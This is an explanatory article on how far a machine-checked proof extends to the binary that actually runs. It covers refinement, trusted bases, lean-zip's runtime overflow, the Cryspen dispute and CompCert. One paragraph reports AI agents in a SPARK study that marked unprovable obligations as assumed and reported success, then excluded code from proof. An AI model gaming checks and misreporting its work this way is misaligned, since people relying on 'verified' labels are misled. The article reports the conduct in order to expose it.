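# How to confirm that the program you run is the one that was proved correct

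## What does a checked proof say about the program that runs?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program meets a precise written requirement. Unlike a test, which runs the program on some inputs, a proof covers all of them. Software that checks such proofs has existed since the late 1960s, and since about 2025 AI systems have been able to write many of the proofs as well as the programs.

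A checked proof establishes a statement about a mathematical object, usually a model of the program's source code. The program that runs is a binary, a file of machine instructions that tools produced from the source and that several parties may have handled since. Extending the guarantee from the model to the binary takes further steps, each with its own kind of evidence.

### Specification, semantics, proof and checker

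A very small function is enough to show all the parts. It clamps a number x to the range between two limits, lo and hi, returning x if it lies within the range and the nearer limit otherwise. A programmer might write it in C as follows.

```c
int clamp(int x, int lo, int hi) {
    if (x < lo) x = lo;
    if (x > hi) x = hi;
    return x;
}
```

The specification is the formal statement of what the function must do. For all integers x, lo and hi with lo ≤ hi, it requires that

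- clamp(x, lo, hi) = lo if x < lo,
- clamp(x, lo, hi) = hi if x > hi,
- clamp(x, lo, hi) = x in every other case.

Nobody can prove this from the program text alone, because the text does not define what `if`, `<` and `=` do. A semantics defines mathematically what each construct of a language does. The program then becomes a mathematical object, called the model, and the specification becomes a claim about that object. The proof goes by cases. If x < lo, the first `if` sets x to lo, and the second changes nothing because lo ≤ hi. If x > hi, then x is also above lo, so only the second `if` changes x, setting it to hi. If x is already between lo and hi, neither `if` changes it.

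A formal proof breaks such an argument into steps that each apply one fixed rule of logic. A proof checker is a program that accepts or rejects the proof, and its kernel is the small core that applies the rules. Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Isabelle are widely used proof checkers.

Pollack (1997), in *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, split the problem of believing such a proof into two questions. The first, "Is it a theorem?", asks whether every step follows a rule. A simple program can check this because it doesn't have to search for the steps. The second, "What theorem is it?", asks whether the formal statement means what its author claims. A human has to judge this because the author's claim is informal. The reader needs the statement, the definitions it depends on and any outstanding assumptions, but can skip the rest, which may run to thousands of lemmas.

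The user therefore doesn't need to trust the author of the proof, because a false step fails the check whether a professor or a language model wrote it. This idea predates language models. In proof-carrying code, an untrusted supplier sends a machine-language program with a proof that it is safe to run, and the recipient checks the proof before running the program. *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* describes such a system, in which the recipient has to trust fewer than 2,700 lines of code.

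Paulson (2022), in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, contrasts two designs for proof checkers. Systems that meet the de Bruijn criterion store the whole low-level proof, so someone who distrusts the supplier can recheck it with their own program. Systems in the LCF tradition, including Isabelle, keep only the theorems. Their programming language ensures that only the kernel's rules can create a value of type "theorem". This is sound if the kernel is, but the basic design produces no certificate to recheck elsewhere.

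An untrusted author can still prove a theorem that guarantees too little. Suppose the author proves only that the result of clamp lies between lo and hi. The theorem is true, but a function that always returns lo also satisfies it. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, give a case from a benchmark of AI systems that translate mathematics into Lean. One system had to translate a false inference: if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the true value is 9 × 5 = 45). Its Lean version declared x to be a natural number. No whole-number power of 3 equals 5, so the premise can never hold, and any conclusion follows from it, including the wrong one.

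An agent can also report a successful proof when parts of the program were only assumed correct or were never checked. In *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026), AI agents wrote and verified security software in SPARK, a subset of the Ada language built for proof. One agent could not prove some of its obligations, so it marked them as assumed and reported success. After a new rule forbade this, an agent excluded many pieces of code from proof. A user can find the assumed obligations by reading the list of assumptions, but can find the excluded code only if the list also covers what nobody tried to prove.

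### The links from specification to running program

A checked proof is about a model of the program. Murray and van Oorschot (2018) argue in *BP* that a proof by itself never establishes a property of a deployed system, even when the model describes the compiled binary instruction by instruction. Their example is the row-hammer attack, which changes memory cells without writing to them. The formal models assume that only a write to a cell can change it, so during the attack the theorem is still true but the memory chip no longer behaves as the model describes.

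Six things stand in a row between the requirement and the running program: the specification, the model of the source, the source, the binary, the file that the user received, and the program as loaded into memory. To see what the links between them demand, take clamp after compilation. For a common family of desktop and server processors, a compiler could produce these 13 bytes, with the instruction's name and effect beside them:

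```
89 F8       mov   eax, edi    copy x to the result
39 F0       cmp   eax, esi    compare the result with lo
0F 4C C6    cmovl eax, esi    if it is less, replace it by lo
39 D0       cmp   eax, edx    compare the result with hi
0F 4F C2    cmovg eax, edx    if it is greater, replace it by hi
C3          ret               return
```

| Link | What someone has to establish for clamp |
|---|---|
| Specification to model | The model meets the specification for all x, lo and hi with lo ≤ hi. This is the part that the checked proof covers. |
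| Model to source | The model matches what C prescribes for these five lines, for instance that `<` compares signed numbers. |
| Source to binary | For every input, the 13 bytes return a result that the source allows. |
| Binary to file received | The user's file contains these bytes and no altered ones. |
| File received to program loaded | The operating system loads this file, nothing changes it in memory, and the processor executes each instruction as the formal description of the processor has it. |

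The link from model to source is not trivial in general, although it looks trivial for clamp. A model of clamp could safely use unlimited integers, because clamp only compares and copies. The same model might not match a function that averaged the two limits, because the sum lo + hi can exceed what a C `int` holds. Such an overflow is undefined behaviour in C, so the compiler may translate it in any way.

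When an AI system reads the source and writes the model by hand, it introduces larger errors. Tolmach and Klaus report a model of ZooKeeper, a coordination service for distributed systems, that kept stale votes which the real code overwrites. They also report that models written by leading AI systems scored near 100% on syntax but around 46% on conformance to the actual code. They therefore prefer a mechanical translation based on a defined semantics, where correcting a faulty rule once repairs every model that used it.

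Most proofs about software cover only the source code. Philipp's agents proved facts about SPARK code, which an ordinary compiler then turned into machine code; Philipp calls this "the standard gap between a verified program and a verified executable". HACL*, a cryptographic library whose generated code runs in Firefox and Linux, has the same gap. *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) explains that its users have to trust the verification framework, one compiler that produces C, another that produces the binary, and any unverified libraries the code calls. Verified compilers, which have a machine-checked proof of their own correctness, exist for some languages and can close much of this gap.

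Another option is to prove the property of the binary directly. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, points out that the user then no longer has to trust the compiler or the semantics of the source language. The proof instead relies on a machine model, which includes a formal semantics of the processor's instructions and any assumptions about the operating system. Keles considers the part that must still be trusted "still huge".

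Users usually check a received file by its digest, a short cryptographic fingerprint computed from all the file's bytes. Finding a second file with the same digest is infeasible. If the eleventh byte of clamp changes from 4F to 4E, a difference of one bit, the last conditional copy acts in exactly the wrong cases, so clamp(50, 0, 100) returns 100 and clamp(1000, 0, 100) returns 1000. The proof of clamp is still valid, but if the builder published the digest of the original file, the user can compute the digest of the copy and see that the two differ.

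Matching digests show only that two files are the same, not that the program is correct. A digest also covers the whole file, and clamp may be only a tiny part of it. A proof about clamp does not cover the rest, which includes the runtime. The runtime is support code, such as memory allocation, that the programmer did not write and the toolchain links in.

### Why the guarantees add up

Refinement is the relation that lets separate results join into one. A lower-level program refines a higher-level one if every behaviour of the lower is a behaviour that the higher allows. Leroy, in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, gives the definition used for CompCert, a verified C compiler. A behaviour there records whether the program terminates, runs forever or "goes wrong" (performs an undefined operation), along with its sequence of inputs and outputs. Write S ⇓ B for "program S can run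 with behaviour B", and call S safe if it can never go wrong. Then the compiled program C refines S when

S safe ⟹ (for every B: C ⇓ B ⟹ S ⇓ B).

Leroy considers the stricter demand that the source program S and the compiled program C have exactly the same behaviours, and rejects it as unusable. The C language leaves open the order in which a program evaluates some expressions, and a compiler has to pick one. A compiler may also delete a division by zero whose result nobody uses, so the binary no longer fails where the source did.

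Suppose someone has proved that S is safe and that all its behaviours satisfy a specification. By refinement, every behaviour of the binary C is also a behaviour of S, so it satisfies the specification too. C cannot go wrong either, because then S could also go wrong. This argument doesn't depend on what the specification is, so the same refinement proof works for any property of behaviours that someone later proves of the source.

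Refinement is also transitive, so if C refines an intermediate program and that program refines S, then C refines S. A compiler with many passes can therefore have a separate proof for each pass. The chain of proofs can also extend above the source code. The operating-system kernel seL4 has machine-checked proofs that its specification enforces certain security properties, that its C code implements the specification and, in some configurations, that the binary implements the C code. Together, the three proofs show that the binary has those security properties.

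This definition applies only if S is safe. If the source can go wrong on some input, the definition guarantees nothing about the binary, even for inputs on which the source behaves well.

### Secrecy and timing

The argument works for properties that one can judge from each run on its own, such as "the result lies between lo and hi". Secrecy in general cannot be judged this way. *Journey Beyond Full Abstraction* (2018) separates properties of individual runs from hyperproperties, which concern several runs together. Its standard example of a hyperproperty is noninterference, which requires that an observer see no difference between two runs that differ only in their secret inputs.

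Refinement can fail to preserve secrecy. Suppose a source program returns 0 or 1, the language leaves the choice open, and the binary always returns the last bit of a secret key. The source allows every run of the binary, yet the binary leaks that bit. *Witnessing Secure Compilation* (2019) states that well-known results guarantee that refinement preserves all properties of single runs, but it reports no known corresponding theorem for security hyperproperties.

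If the source permits only one outcome for each input, the compiler has no choice of outcome, so secrecy of the outputs does carry over to the compiled program. Timing is still not covered, because the usual semantics does not count it as part of behaviour. The compiler that produced the 13 bytes above used conditional copies, but it could have used jumps, which skip instructions and may take longer for some values of x than for others. Both versions refine the source, but if x is secret, an attacker who times the version with jumps can learn something about it. Bhargavan describes this as a systematic problem for cryptographic libraries written in high-level languages, because compilers turn code written to run in constant time into code that branches, and claims no proof of side-channel resistance for the compiled executable. The confidentiality proof of seL4 also excludes timing.

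### The trusted base

The trusted base is everything that the proof does not cover but that must be correct for the guarantee to hold. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* gives an unusually full list. It includes about 340 lines of assembly code on ARM processors, about 1,200 lines of boot code, and the hardware and its caches. Any devices that write to memory without going through the processor must be absent or work correctly. The logic must also be consistent and the prover correct. The compiler and linker must be trusted too, except on architectures where the project has verified the binary.

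A list like this is what makes a proof useful in practice. Murray and van Oorschot quote Gerwin Klein, who explained in 2009 that the seL4 proof takes 7,500 lines of C "out of the equation" and leaves the human analyst to examine the rest. Attackers will examine the rest too, and proved systems have failed there. Some accounts leave items off the list. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes a future in which an AI writes the program and the proof, a verified compiler translates them, and the user needs to trust only the specification and the proof checker. The user would also have to trust the semantics on which the compiler's proof rests, the delivery of the file, and the machine.

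### More proofs, from authors nobody knows

For decades, proofs took so much work that few people had to consider this question. According to Kleppmann's *Prediction* (2025), the proof of seL4 took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines for 8,700 lines of C. In 2026 the work required fell sharply. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* reports that an AI agent produced a 7,800-line proof about a compiler in about four days, while a comparable proof had taken several months by hand. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports proofs of security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Kohli and Chaudhuri's *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (2026) describes over three million lines of proof, written by AI agents, about the core cryptography of the messaging service Signal.

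Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the volume of "formally verified software" perhaps a thousandfold. When verification was the work of a small circle of researchers, a reader could rely on peer review and on the reputation of the researchers, who had an interest in not proving trivialities. Neither scales to this volume, so readers have to rely more on evidence that a stranger can check. In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), de Moura, who represents the organisation behind Lean, recommends a small kernel with independent reimplementations and a verifier that does not come from the AI's vendor. The recommendation suits Lean's own position, but a vendor that verifies its own AI's output does have a conflict of interest.

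Independently checking a proof confirms the theorem but doesn't establish which file the theorem is about. Philipp (2026) goes further than most in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, where AI agents write all the code and proofs, humans review only the specifications, and each product comes with a manifest of what its user must still trust. No party outside the agents' environment has yet signed these manifests or linked them to the digest of a binary.

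## How have proved programs gone wrong outside their proofs?

Several programs with machine-checked proofs have turned out to contain bugs. Most of the bugs were in code the proofs did not cover, and some were in the specifications. One of these programs is lean-zip, a compression library that AI agents wrote and proved in Lean in early 2026.

### The theorem about lean-zip

The model for lean-zip was zlib, a widely used C library for compressing data. De Moura reports that Kim Morrison, an engineer at the organisation behind Lean, had Claude, a general-purpose AI, convert it to Lean. Claude first wrote a readable version, which passed zlib's existing tests, and then stated and proved properties of it. A faster version, with a proof that it is equivalent to the readable one, was still unfinished in February 2026.

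The main theorem is that, for every sequence of bytes shorter than 1 GiB (2^30 bytes) and at every compression level, compressing the sequence and then decompressing the result gives back the original without an error. De Moura calls the size limit an artefact of the way Claude built the proof; the compression format does not require it. In a later version of the theorem, which the Lean team presented in a talk, the caller chooses the limit.

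The round-trip theorem relates lean-zip's compressor to its decompressor. It would still be true if both returned their input unchanged, so it doesn't show that the compressed output is smaller or that other programs can read it. The evidence for compatibility is the test suite. The theorem also doesn't cover files that lean-zip's compressor did not produce, such as damaged or hostile ones.

De Moura argues for a platform that holds code and proofs together, "with no translation gap". Lean removes one translation because it compiles the same functions that appear in the theorem, but the running program still depends on the compiler and the runtime.

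### 105 million executions

Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports an experiment from April 2026 in which a Claude agent fuzzed lean-zip. The experimenter first removed the theorems and documentation, in case knowing about the proofs made the agent give up early. The agent's 16 fuzzers tested compression, decompression and the unpacking of ZIP and tar archives, with 105,823,818 executions over about 19 hours. The agent also wrote 48 attack files modelled on known zlib flaws and used tools that detect memory errors even when the program doesn't crash.

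The agent found a heap buffer overflow (a write past the end of a block of memory) in Lean's runtime and a denial-of-service bug in lean-zip's archive parser, which no theorem covered. It found no memory errors in the verified code.

The overflow comes from one addition. When a Lean program needs an array of n bytes, the runtime requests 24 + n bytes, of which 24 are for a header. A 64-bit processor keeps only the remainder of such a sum after division by 2^64. For the largest possible n, which is 2^64 − 1, the result is

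24 + (2^64 − 1) = 2^64 + 23, which wraps round to 23.

The runtime therefore requests 23 bytes, too few even for the header, and then tries to read up to 2^64 − 1 bytes from the file into the space behind the header. All the data it reads lands outside the requested block. The sum wraps only for the 24 largest values of n, so ordinary use would rarely trigger the bug. An attacker can choose n, though, because a ZIP archive records the compressed size of each file. A 156-byte archive with that field set to its maximum was enough to trigger the bug.

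Five lines of Lean trigger the same overflow without lean-zip, since every Lean program that allocates a byte array uses this part of the runtime. According to the release notes dated 14 April (Lean, 2026), version 4.29.1 fixes the bug, so the faulty read now ends in an out-of-memory error. The developers also added overflow checks to the other relevant allocation paths, so a similar mistake there would crash the program instead of corrupting its memory.

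The denial of service happens because lean-zip's archive parser passes the size field to the read function without comparing it with the length of the file. If the field is set to several exabytes, the sum doesn't wrap round, but the machine can't supply that much memory and the program stops. The standard `unzip` tool makes this comparison first, and doing the same in lean-zip would have prevented both bugs.

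Neither bug refuted a theorem. A counterexample to the round-trip theorem would be a sequence of bytes under 1 GiB that lean-zip compresses and then fails to restore. The archives crashed the program while it was still reading the file, a step no theorem covered. The round-trip theorem is true whatever the memory allocator does, but the running program behaves as the theorem describes only if the allocator works, so the runtime is part of the trusted base.

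The clean result is good evidence that the verified code is memory-safe, but weaker evidence that the proofs are the reason. Lean's rules already prevent most memory errors, and the experiment had no unproved Lean program for comparison. The tools looked for crashes and memory errors, so they could have missed incorrect output.

### The dispute over verified cryptographic libraries

The company Cryspen develops libcrux and hpke-rs, two cryptographic libraries in Rust, and has verified parts of its code. In *Verification Theatre*, Kobeissi (2026) counts thirteen vulnerabilities in these libraries that escaped verification. Nine were in unverified code and four were in the specifications and proofs.

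One of the nine, a byte-order error, caused real decryption failures in Signal. Another, in hpke-rs, was an overflow similar to the one in Lean's runtime. To encrypt safely, hpke-rs needs a new number, called a nonce, for each message under the same key. It derived the nonces from a 32-bit counter, which silently returned to zero after 2^32 messages in release builds, so the nonces repeated. When nonces repeat with AES-GCM, a widely used cipher, an attacker can forge messages.

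The other four concern the evidence itself. One is in the specification of ML-KEM, a standard for agreeing on keys that is meant to withstand quantum computers. ML-KEM shortens numbers between 0 and 3328 to d bits and later restores them approximately. To restore x, the standard requires 3329·x / 2^d, rounded to the nearest integer. The usual way to round is to add half the divisor and then drop the remainder:

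- the standard: (3329·x + 2^(d−1)) / 2^d, without remainder
- Cryspen's specification: (3329·x + 1664) / 2^d, without remainder

The constant 1664 is half of 3329, rounded down. It is correct for the opposite operation, which divides by 3329, and someone evidently copied it from there. For d = 1 and x = 0, the standard gives 0 and the specification gives 832. According to *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026), published by Kobeissi's own firm, Symbolic Software, the two formulas disagree on every input for five values of d. That is slightly too strong, since both give 0 for d = 11 and x = 0, but the specification is clearly wrong.

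The Rust code used the correct formula, so any attempt to prove that it met this specification would have failed and exposed the mistake. Nobody noticed because Cryspen's build settings made the checker accept the module without checking its proofs. A second error in the ML-KEM specification, a missing conversion step in encryption, went unnoticed for the same reason.

The third defect was a false lemma that numbers decoded from 12 bits always fit in a single bit, although they can be as large as 4095. By default, the build skipped the proofs of slow modules, including the one containing this lemma, and Symbolic Software found no automated job that enabled them. Cryspen's status page still listed the module as fully verified. The fourth defect was a wrong specification of multiplication in ML-DSA, a signature standard. Other proofs had assumed this specification as an axiom.

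Bhargavan, Cryspen's chief research scientist, replied to Kobeissi's first findings on 12 February 2026. He wrote that "no bugs have been found in the verified code" so far. He also acknowledged that the guarantees cover only the verified modules, that libcrux is a pre-release library, and that he had introduced one of its recent bugs himself, in a code path that his test machines never ran. Symbolic Software responded to his claim about the verified code by publishing the two specification errors and the false lemma.

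Bhargavan also describes nine years of experience with the older library HACL*, which has 245,000 lines of verified source. Its developers twice found errors in the specifications. More often, users found errors in the roughly 1,800 lines of unverified C that connect the generated code to each platform. Most of the bugs in Kobeissi's count were also in unverified code.

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a bug in verified code. None of the three defects Symbolic Software published in its answer was a fault in the Rust code, so Bhargavan's sentence is defensible if "code" means only the program. But for someone who relies on the label "verified", an unchecked proof is a serious fault, because the module has then been checked only by reviews and tests.

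Bhargavan writes that developers must re-verify all the code before merging any change, whereas Symbolic Software quotes settings that exempt slow modules from this check. Both firms have a commercial interest in the dispute, but the settings are in a public repository and support Symbolic Software on this point. Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic library, and concluded that projects differ mainly in how well they document the scope of their proofs and whether they run the proofs automatically.

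### When the model differs from the source

Cryspen verifies its Rust code using a tool called hax, which translates the code into a prover's language. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (2026) notes that an independent analysis found that hax's translations of certain code patterns differ in meaning from the original Rust. The paper's proofs therefore cover only simple functions, with bounded loops and no side effects, for which it describes the translation as reliable.

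To verify SymCrypt, the main cryptographic library in Windows, Microsoft uses two tools to translate Rust code into Lean. Charon takes the code from the Rust compiler in an intermediate form, and Aeneas turns that into Lean functions. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (Ho, Fournet and colleagues, 2026) reports 237,000 lines of Lean about 16,700 lines of Rust.

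One example is a short function that replaces x by its remainder after division by 3329, using multiplications instead of a division. In Rust, the result of a multiplication can exceed 64 bits, so Aeneas translates each arithmetic step into an operation that may fail, and the proof must show that none fails when x is below 6658. A proof about the message counter in hpke-rs that used this translation could not have got past the step that adds 1 unless the developers had first limited the number of messages.

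The user has to trust both tools, because neither comes with a proof for each translation. The user also has to trust handwritten models of functions that use raw pointers or concurrency, which Aeneas does not support. Intrinsics, the functions that stand for special processor instructions, need handwritten models too, and Ho and colleagues transcribed those models from the manufacturers' manuals. AI agents helped with this formalisation, but only an expert can check whether a model of an instruction matches the manual. An author could hide a flaw in such a model, and every proof that used the model would still pass.

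Even when a program is both written and proved in Lean, a function's compiled code can differ from its logical definition. Some proofs use `native_decide`, which runs compiled code and accepts the result. If that code is wrong, `native_decide` can prove a false statement. cmlsharp (2025), a Lean user, reported a bug of this kind in December 2025, and the developers quickly fixed it. Another user in the same discussion described such bugs as well known. Ho and colleagues list `native_decide` among the things they trust.

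### A theorem that covers one way of using the code

A theorem can also cover only part of what users do, even when the proof and the translation are correct. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) gives a constructed example in which a small library opens a stream of data, reads from it in pieces and closes it. The specification comes from an existing fuzz test, which opens the stream, reads only once and closes it. A prover can establish that this test never crashes on any input up to 64 MB.

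The library nevertheless has a bug that can appear on the second read. When a program asks for more data than is left, the library should cut the request down to the remaining bytes, but it compares the request with the total length instead. Suppose the stream holds 64 bytes and a program reads 40 bytes twice. Only 24 bytes remain before the second read, but the library copies 40 because 40 is less than 64, and so reads 16 bytes past the end. The theorem is still true because the test never reads twice.

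Lim and colleagues propose tests whose input can encode any legal sequence of library calls, so that a proof covers every program that uses the library correctly. Such proofs are harder because they must account for sequences of any length and for the state the library keeps between calls.

Similar defects have appeared in ordinary verification projects. *Verifying Verified Code* (2021) re-examined code that others had verified and found non-trivial bugs in its specifications, some of them years old. In one case, the verifiers had replaced a function with a simplified stand-in to save effort, and a mistake in the stand-in hid an error in the specification.

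### Which techniques would have caught these failures

| Failure | Where the chain broke | What would have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Overflow in Lean's runtime | Source to binary, where the runtime joins the program | A proof about the whole binary, runtime included |
| Crash in lean-zip's archive parser | Specification: none existed for the parser | A theorem that the program never crashes, whatever the archive |
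| Repeated nonces in hpke-rs | Specification: no proof covered the counter | A proof that the counter never overflows |
| Wrong ML-KEM specification and false lemma | Specification and proof: the build skipped the proofs | A full check that exempts no module |
| Differences between Rust and hax's model | Model to source | A proof about the binary, which needs no model of the source |
| Out-of-bounds second read | Specification: it covered a single use | A specification that covers every legal use |

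A verified compiler would not by itself have prevented the overflow in Lean's runtime. The allocator is written in C++, which defines this kind of sum to wrap round, so a faithful compiler reproduces the mistake. Comparing the binary with the C++ source would have found no difference. Verified compilers have also had bugs in their own unverified code. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) traces CompCert's bugs to such code, mostly in the last stage, which prints the assembly code.

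Digests, reproducible builds and remote attestation would not have caught any of these failures, because nobody had tampered with the files. A signed statement about the ML-KEM proofs could have helped if it had listed the modules the checker skipped.

An author can plant a flaw without forging a proof by putting it in a parser that has no theorems about it. Before relying on lean-zip, a user would have to trust its archive parser, Lean's compiler and the runtime, and judge whether recovering the original data after compression and decompression is the property that matters. For Rust code like SymCrypt's, the user also has to trust the Rust compiler, the translation into Lean and the hand-written models.

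## Can a compiler be proved correct?

A proof about source code carries over to the binary only if the compiler translates the source faithfully, and ordinary compilers sometimes don't. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a tiny function that checks whether 1 is greater than 255. The version of GCC that shipped with Ubuntu Linux 8.04.1 compiled it to return true. The source was correct, so no proof about it could have revealed the error.

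One remedy is to prove the compiler correct, once, for every program it accepts. The first such proof appeared in 1967 and covered only arithmetic expressions. CompCert, which Xavier Leroy and colleagues at the French research institute INRIA have developed since about 2005, covers almost all of C. Its proof is about 100,000 lines long in the Rocq prover and took six person-years, according to *The structure of CompCert* by AbsInt, the company that sells the compiler.

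### The theorem

The manual of CompCert gives the theorem for every source program S and every compiled program C. If the compiler turns S into C without reporting an error, then each observable behaviour of C improves on a behaviour that S allows. With S ⇓ B again meaning that S can run with behaviour B, this is

Comp(S) = OK(C) ⟹ (for every B: C ⇓ B ⟹ for some B′: S ⇓ B′ and B improves on B′).

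B improves on B′ if the two are equal, or if B′ ends in an undefined operation and B matches B′ up to that operation. If S has no undefined behaviour, the two must be equal, so C refines S.

CompCert treats three things as observable: each system call, with its arguments and result; each access to a volatile variable, which C programs use to communicate with devices; and whether and how the program ends. It ignores running time and memory use. The semantics gives every program unlimited memory, so a binary that runs out of stack space doesn't contradict the theorem.

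The wording with "improves" also helps when a program has undefined behaviour on only some inputs. On all other inputs, the binary still has to match the source, which Leroy's simpler definition doesn't guarantee.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that compilation succeeds. A compiler that rejected every program would satisfy it, so users have to test whether CompCert accepts the programs they care about.

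### Eight languages between C and assembly

CompCert covers the distance from C to assembly, the readable form of machine instructions, in small steps. Averill (2026), in *Certified Compilers*, lists the eight intermediate languages:

| Language | What changes from the language before |
|---|---|
| Clight | Expressions no longer have side effects |
| C#minor | C's types disappear, and each operation states what kind of number it works on |
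| Cminor | Variables whose address the program uses get an explicit place on the stack |
| CminorSel | Operations are those that the target processor offers |
| RTL | The program becomes a graph of simple instructions on an unlimited supply of registers |
| LTL | Real processor registers and stack slots replace the unlimited supply |
| Linear | The graph becomes a list of instructions with labels and jumps |
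| Mach | Each function's stack area gets its exact layout |

Each language has its own formal semantics, and each translation or optimisation has its own proof. The manual lists 15 passes. The formal theorem in CompCert's *Module Compiler* combines 21 steps, some of which only clean up the output of other steps.

Other compilers can reuse part of the existing proof by translating their code into one of the intermediate languages it covers. Averill describes a translator from the internal language of Cranelift, a code generator for Rust and WebAssembly, into Cminor. Only that translation needs a new proof, since the existing one covers compilation from Cminor to assembly.

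### Constant propagation, one step at a time

To prove that a pass preserves behaviour, Leroy (2009), in *A formally verified compiler back-end*, compares the original program with the transformed one as both run. The state of a running program consists of its current position, the values in its registers and memory, and the function calls it has yet to return from. The proof defines a relation between states of the two programs and establishes three facts:

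- The starting states are related.
- If two states are related and the original takes a step, the transformed program can take a step with the same observable events, and the resulting states are related again.
- If two states are related and the original has finished, the transformed program has finished with the same result.

The two programs then match over their whole runs, by induction. People usually draw the middle condition as a square, with the original program's step down one side and the matching step down the other. They call this a simulation diagram.

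Constant propagation is an optimisation that replaces calculations whose result the compiler can work out in advance. In this example, n is an input.

```
     original         after constant propagation
1    x = 6            x = 6
2    y = x * 7        y = 42
3    z = y + n        z = n + 42
4    return z         return z
```

The compiler first analyses the original. For every line and register, it records either a known value or "unknown". Before line 2 it records that x is 6, and before line 3 that x is 6 and y is 42. It records n as unknown everywhere. If two paths through a program met at some line with different values for x, it would record x as unknown there.

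For this pass, two states are related if both programs are at the same line with the same registers and memory, and the register values agree with the analysis. Suppose both programs are at line 2 in related states. Since the states are related, x is 6, so the original program multiplies 6 by 7 and stores 42 in y. The transformed program also stores 42 in y, and both move to line 3. Neither step involves the outside world, so the observable events match. The registers are still equal and agree with the analysis for line 3, so the new states are related and the square is complete.

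This works because the relation requires states to agree with the analysis. If x were 5, the original program would store 35 and the transformed program 42. The relation excludes such a state, and the proof has to show that no run can reach one.

Leroy's proof applies this reasoning to every kind of instruction. Its main lemma is that if an operation's arguments agree with the analysis, so does its result. The proof does not require the analysis to be as precise as possible. If the analysis finds no solution within a fixed number of rounds, the compiler records every register as unknown. This is always correct and turns the optimisation off.

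Some passes delete instructions, so the original program sometimes takes a step when the transformed program doesn't. If this could happen without limit, an original that loops forever without output could match a program that has stopped. The proof therefore assigns a natural number to each state and shows that it decreases whenever only the original takes a step. Because a natural number can't decrease forever, the transformed program must eventually take a step too. CompCert's *Correctness proof for constant propagation* now uses this kind of argument, whereas the 2009 version matched each step of the original with exactly one step of the transformed program.

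These diagrams show that the compiled program can do what the source does, but the theorem also rules out any other behavior. CompCert's model of assembly is deterministic, so the compiled program has only one possible run for given inputs, and that run must be the one that matches the source. C leaves some evaluation orders open, so the proof first fixes one order and separately shows that C allows it.

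### Register allocation: an unproved algorithm with a proved checker

RTL programs can use any number of registers, but a processor has only a few dozen. Register allocation determines which values share a register. Two values can't share one if the program still needs both at the same time.

In the original four lines above, the program needs n until line 3, so neither x nor y can share a register with n. The program last uses x in line 2, where it also computes y, so x and y can share one. The compiler builds a graph with an edge between any two values that cannot share a register. Allocating registers then amounts to colouring the graph so that no edge joins two values of the same colour.

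Checking a colouring is much easier than finding a good one, and the fast algorithms for finding one rely on heuristics and on data structures that are awkward to reason about. In the version Leroy described in 2009, an unproved OCaml program produces a colouring. A short checker, written and proved correct in Rocq, then confirms that the two ends of every edge have different colours and that integers and floating-point numbers go to the right kind of register. If the allocator put y and n in the same register, line 2 would overwrite n, but the checker would find the edge between them and stop the compilation.

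A bug in the allocator can thus produce slow code or an error message, but not wrong code. The theorem about the whole compiler is as strong as if the allocator itself had been proved correct.

The proof still needs the right relation between states. Leroy's relation requires an RTL register to have the same value as the place it was moved to only if the program will still use that value. Requiring this of every register would fail after line 2, where x is 6 and y is 42 but their shared register holds 42. Leroy's relation allows the mismatch in x because the program won't use x again.

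### Testing with random programs

Yang and colleagues spent three years testing eleven C compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. Each program ends by printing a checksum of its variables. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the checksums, treating the majority result as correct. This only works if a program has a single meaning, so Csmith avoids all 191 kinds of undefined behaviour in the 1999 C standard and doesn't depend on any of the 52 choices that the standard leaves to the compiler.

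Every compiler the researchers tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. They reported more than 325 bugs, including 202 in LLVM and 79 in GCC. GCC's developers rated 25 of the GCC bugs serious enough to hold up a release.

CompCert also had bugs. Csmith exposed six that silently produced wrong code, all in unproved parts of the front end. For example, `-1 <= (1 && x)` is true because the right-hand side is 0 or 1, but CompCert's code returned false. Two other bugs produced stack offsets too large for the PowerPC instruction that contained them, and the assembler rejected them. Partly in response, CompCert's main developer extended the proof to C's implicit conversions between number types.

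By early 2011, Yang and colleagues had tested CompCert's development version for about six CPU-years without finding any wrong code. Every other compiler in their study produced wrong code and had errors in its optimisations, which they didn't find in CompCert. This is good evidence that the proof prevents the bugs it is meant to prevent. The evidence doesn't cover floating-point arithmetic, dynamic memory or recursion, because Csmith, which generated the test programs, didn't include them at the time. Miscompilation was also becoming rare in ordinary compilers. In a separate run with a million random programs, the newest version of GCC tested gave wrong results 0.0054% of the time, and the newest version of LLVM 0.0002%.

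More recent tests have again found errors outside the proof. The developers of CompCert-KVX, a variant for a Kalray processor, regularly use Csmith and a newer generator, YARPGen, to produce random programs, which they compile with both GCC and their own compiler. Random programs revealed that CompCert-KVX printed the instruction "nand" as "and", which inverts every bit of the result.

### What CompCert's guarantee rests on

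David Monniaux and Sylvain Boulmé report this bug in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*. They looked for errors in everything the guarantee depends on other than the proof.

**Reading the source.** An external preprocessor handles the C file before CompCert parses it. CompCert's parser has been proved correct, but the next step, which resolves names and types, has not. In one test program, a function declared a four-character array `t` and, on the same line, a second array as large as `t`. CompCert took the second array's size from a three-character global array also called `t`. The correctness theorem still held, but for a program with the wrong array size instead of the one the programmer wrote.

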